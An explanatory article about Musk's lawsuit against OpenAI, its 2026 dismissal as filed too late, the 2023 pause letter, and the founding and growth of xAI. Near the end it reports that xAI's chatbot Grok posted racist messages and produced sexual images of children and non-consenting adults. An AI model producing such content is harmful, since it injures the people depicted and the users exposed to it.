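Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and covered three claims. Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that trust. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves and Microsoft of helping. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk wanted any award to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

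On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

The claims had different time limits. Finet's *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* gives three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from August 2024 gives the first two dates below. The date for Microsoft, which Musk added to the case in November 2024, comes from MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

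| Claim | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | three years | August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | two years | August 2022 |
| Helping the breach (Microsoft) | three years | November 2021 |

MLex's summary of the verdict form gives August 2021 for every claim except the one against Microsoft and doesn't mention a two-year limit. The Dubai remarks came after all of these dates, so the difference doesn't affect them. If Musk had first discovered what he was complaining about in February 2023, he would have sued in time.

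The main question at the trial was therefore what he had known earlier. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the for-profit talks of 2017, the capped-profit company of 2019 and a September 2020 tweet in which Musk called Microsoft's exclusive licence "the opposite of open" and said that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He made nearly the same accusation in February 2023, but the tweet came almost four years before he sued.

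Musk replied that the 2019 company had not broken the promise, because it capped investors' returns, and that Altman had reassured him in 2020 that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He testified that he realised what had happened only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal, since nobody would invest so much without expecting a large return. His side also argued that the deal had removed the profit caps. That is doubtful, since OpenAI still described its structure as capped-profit in May 2025, when it announced plans to replace that structure.

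Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans "as early as 2021", while Finet says he knew before 2021. The jurors did not give a date. According to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they ticked "yes" when asked whether each of the two main claims was filed too late, and the form's instructions were then to skip everything else.

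Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision, saying it meant Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's account of when he found out, which makes the surprise in his 2023 tweet less believable. But it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him, a point Murray and Andhov (2026) also stressed in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The court also did not consider how dangerous AI is. Gonzalez Rogers kept that subject largely out of the trial and would not let the AI researcher Stuart Russell use the word "extinction" in front of the jury.

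### OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, eight months after rejecting a $97 billion offer from Musk and other investors for the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. This is a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Investors' returns are no longer capped. In the reorganisation, the foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, and the foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

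Musk's description fits OpenAI better now than it did in 2023, because investors' profits are no longer capped. The foundation's stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the time of the trial, so OpenAI can fairly say that the charity is rich, but the charity's independence is harder to defend. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the two boards shared all but one member and calls it very unlikely that the foundation would ever overrule the company.

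Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial had covered only three of his dozens of claims, and Molo said he would ask permission to appeal before the rest were resolved. Musk faces a difficult appeal because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge considered the timing a question of fact. *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) quotes a law professor as saying that the advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would instead review Gonzalez Rogers's decision.

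In March 2027 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear a separate suit in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple settled its part of the case in September.

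## How do the remarks relate to the pause letter and to Musk's own AI company?

Musk's speech came five weeks before the pause letter, and nothing on record shows that one led to the other. He signed the letter but did not write it, according to the people who did. He had incorporated his own AI company, without announcing it, thirteen days before the date on the letter. This gives some support to the accusation that he wanted to slow OpenAI down while he caught up, although the letter was poorly suited to that purpose.

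### February and March 2023

Musk spoke during a rush of AI launches, and people inside the industry were already asking for regulation.

- 5 February: Time published an interview in which Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that regulators needed to get involved and that it was "not too early", as Mollman (2023), in *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. 'can be used by bad actors'*, reported that day.
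- 6 February: Google announced its chatbot, Bard.
- 7 February: Microsoft announced the new Bing.
- 15 February: Musk spoke in Dubai.
- 27 February: The Information's *Fighting 'Woke AI,' Musk Recruits Team to Develop OpenAI Rival* (2023) reported that he had approached AI researchers "in recent weeks" about a laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Reuters' *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023) repeated the story the next day.
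- 1 March: Musk told investors at a Tesla event that AI "stresses me out" and that some regulatory authority should oversee its development, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*.
- 9 March: Musk incorporated X.AI Corp., now known as xAI, as a for-profit company. The date comes from Nevada's business register, in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023).
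- 14 March: OpenAI released GPT-4.
- 22 March: This is the date on the pause letter. The press covered it widely a week later, on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures, Musk's among them.

Musk was probably already recruiting for a competitor to OpenAI when he spoke in Dubai on 15 February. The 27 February report places his approaches in "recent weeks" but gives no exact dates. If they began before the speech, he had a competing interest when he said he had no stake in OpenAI, a remark that made him sound like a critic with nothing to gain.

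He also told the Tesla investors, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it." He incorporated X.AI eight days later.

### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the letter as *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Under this proposal, companies could keep selling their existing systems, and most AI research could continue.

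Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". No developer knew how to show that in 2023, so a pause continuing until the rules worked would have lasted much longer than six months. The institute partly acknowledged this in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the wider work would "undoubtedly take longer".

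The letter was vague about how anyone would check compliance. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", but did not specify who would inspect them or how to measure a system's power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, complained to Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). The institute's answer was to measure and limit the total computation used in a training run. That test is workable in principle, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have set the limit without its help.

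If the companies did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter also wanted governments to:

- create regulators dedicated to AI;
- track the most capable systems and large stocks of computing power;
- support auditing, certification and ways of telling real material from synthetic;
- make someone legally liable for harm that AI causes;
- pay for safety research, and for institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption.

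The institute cited as a precedent the biologists who halted some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) in the 1970s, until attendees at a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on safety rules. The precedent shows that researchers can stop voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence about companies, because most of those biologists worked in universities and were not competing for customers.

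### The letter beside the speech

| | Dubai speech | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | One of the biggest risks to civilization, with no account of how | Propaganda, lost jobs, and machine minds that might "outsmart, obsolete and replace us" |
| Who should act | Governments | Laboratories first, and governments if they did not |
| Slowing AI down | An acceptable side effect of safety rules | The immediate aim |
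| Systems covered | AI in general | Only those more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Length of any halt | None proposed | At least six months |
| Kind of oversight | Like that of cars, aircraft and medicine | New AI regulators, with audits and liability |
| Openness | A complaint that OpenAI was now closed | A request for ways to track leaked models |

Musk's remarks and the pause letter both called for regulators and acknowledged that AI could do a great deal of good, but the letter demanded much more. Under the rules for cars, aircraft and medicine, a company can go ahead with any product that meets the safety requirements. The letter called for a halt to every system stronger than GPT-4, on the grounds that AI had no such requirements yet.

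Musk went from accepting that rules "may slow down AI a little bit" to backing a complete pause in frontier AI development. GPT-4 was released in between and may have alarmed him, though he had predicted such a model in Dubai. The letter also asked for ways to track leaked models, which is in tension with his complaint that OpenAI no longer published its models.

### What Musk had to do with it

The institute said its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. It said the other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting it.

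Both statements come from an organisation with a reason to play down a controversial backer. No published evidence contradicts either statement, though, and the authors didn't need Musk to give them the idea, since Russell had published a book on the risk of losing control of AI in 2019.

Musk had a long connection with the institute. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk also advised, wrote that most of the money would fund technical work and the rest would go to fields such as law and economics. He was still on the institute's scientific advisory board in March 2022, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*.

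Early news reports overstated Musk's share of the funding. Breen, in *Elon Musk Says We Should Stop Rapid AI Development Right Now*, described the institute as "predominantly funded" by the Musk Foundation and two other bodies, citing a European Union register. Reuters had called the foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major donor". The largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who gave cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. Musk's 2015 gift was about 1.5% of that amount.

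The institute says in its *Finances* statement that donors do not influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board. This is easier to believe because the institute did not depend on Musk's money after Buterin's gift.

### Did he want to slow OpenAI down?

OpenAI (2025) made this charge in an April court filing against Musk. It said he "quietly created" xAI and days later "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, especially Musk, caught up. OpenAI was his opponent in the case, but the dates in this part of its filing match the public record.

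The secrecy around the company's incorporation is the best evidence for the charge. The incorporation became public only on 14 April 2023, according to AFP's *Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023), more than two weeks after the letter made the news. People who saw Musk's name on the letter could not know that he had already formed a company. Silicon Republic also relayed a report from that month that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips AI companies use for training, for a Twitter data centre.

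The letter's proposed pause on training models stronger than GPT-4 happened to suit a company entering the field late. OpenAI was the only company known to have a model as strong as GPT-4, so a pause would have stopped it first, while a new company could still have trained models up to that level. The letter also said that decisions about developing advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It was odd for Musk to sign this while preparing to become one of the people making those decisions.

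At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the pause letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. His description of the letter is accurate but does not explain the omission. The same report says Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but the Nevada record and the date on the letter show that he incorporated the company first.

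Good evidence also supports Musk's side. He had been warning about AI since 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). He had no AI company to protect then, although he had been an early investor in DeepMind. Bengio and Russell also signed the letter, and neither was building a rival to ChatGPT.

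A six-month pause would also have done little for Musk. The institute argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and xAI's history supports this. The company announced its chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, eight months after incorporating, and in its own tests the model did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4. OpenAI would not have lost much either. Altman said at an MIT event in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. When the letter came out, Musk wrote on Twitter that the leading developers would not heed it.

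Musk said he founded xAI for safety reasons. In April 2023 he told the television host Tucker Carlson that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. He announced xAI on 12 July, gave understanding the universe as its purpose, and named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as its adviser. On the same day he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would build one himself. His argument that a curious AI would spare humans is weak, because people harm many things they find interesting, and a curious machine might do the same.

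The Information's report raised another possible motive. Musk had complained that OpenAI was training AI "to be woke", meaning that OpenAI's safeguards stopped ChatGPT from producing text that might offend people. Igor Babuschkin, the former DeepMind researcher Musk was recruiting, said that a chatbot with fewer safeguards was not the objective.

Musk could have held all of these motives at once. In cross-examination, Savitt suggested that Musk's safety concerns seemed to sharpen whenever someone else "had the wheel", as Axios put it in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). This fits Musk's 2017 demand for control of OpenAI. He may still have been sincere, since a person can honestly believe that a dangerous technology is safest in his own hands. But when he signed the letter asking others to pause, he didn't say that he was about to start his own AI company,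 and readers needed to know that to judge his signature.

No court has settled the matter. OpenAI argued at the trial that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a competing business. Law360 reported that the jury never reached that defence because it had already found that he sued too late.

### What came of the letter

No leading laboratory paused. Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had not expected one to. He had wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI should slow down, without being seen as enemies of technology. He considered the letter a success because US Senate hearings followed and politicians had grown comfortable with the subject.

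The letter probably helped draw attention to AI, but Tegmark gives it a lot of credit. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users before the letter, the EU was already writing its AI Act, and GPT-4 would have drawn attention anyway.

Some of the researchers the letter cited were angry. Mitchell and her co-authors, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to a later version of the Reuters story. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter cited, objected to Musk in particular, calling it "pretty rich" for him to sign a warning about propaganda when misinformation had reportedly risen on Twitter under his ownership. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for the data they used to study the problem, which she said had already hampered her laboratory.

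Governments did adopt one of the letter's ideas. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses large-scale risks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the two thresholds. Neither rule stops anyone from training a model, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

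In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter.

### xAI since 2023

Musk's company later trained the kind of model the letter had asked others to stop training, though only after the six months had passed. In August 2024 xAI reported that an early version of Grok-2 was beating GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, in a public ranking based on users' votes. By then xAI was building a data centre called Colossus with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

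In March 2025 xAI took over X, formerly Twitter, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion. SpaceX absorbed the combined business in February 2026 and released Grok 4.5 in July. Grok 4.5 was the first model it trained with the coding company Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). Grok 4.7 followed in September with safety improvements, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

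Musk's xAI has not overtaken OpenAI, the company he said he was worried about. He testified in April 2026 that xAI had a "very small market share", was much smaller than OpenAI and was only "technically" a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. He had a reason to describe xAI as small, since OpenAI's lawyers were arguing that he had sued to hurt a rival.

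Axios noted during the trial that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and produced sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. These failures of ordinary safeguards are different from the catastrophes Musk warned about in Dubai, but they make it hard to accept that xAI has been more careful than the companies he criticised.

xAI also came to resemble his description of OpenAI. It began as a public-benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024, CNBC later reported. It has published the weights of some older Grok models, but when Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had made its advanced versions open source, he replied, "No, but it will." Judge Gonzalez Rogers, speaking while the jury was out of the room, called the whole trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about the risks of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company "in the exact space".
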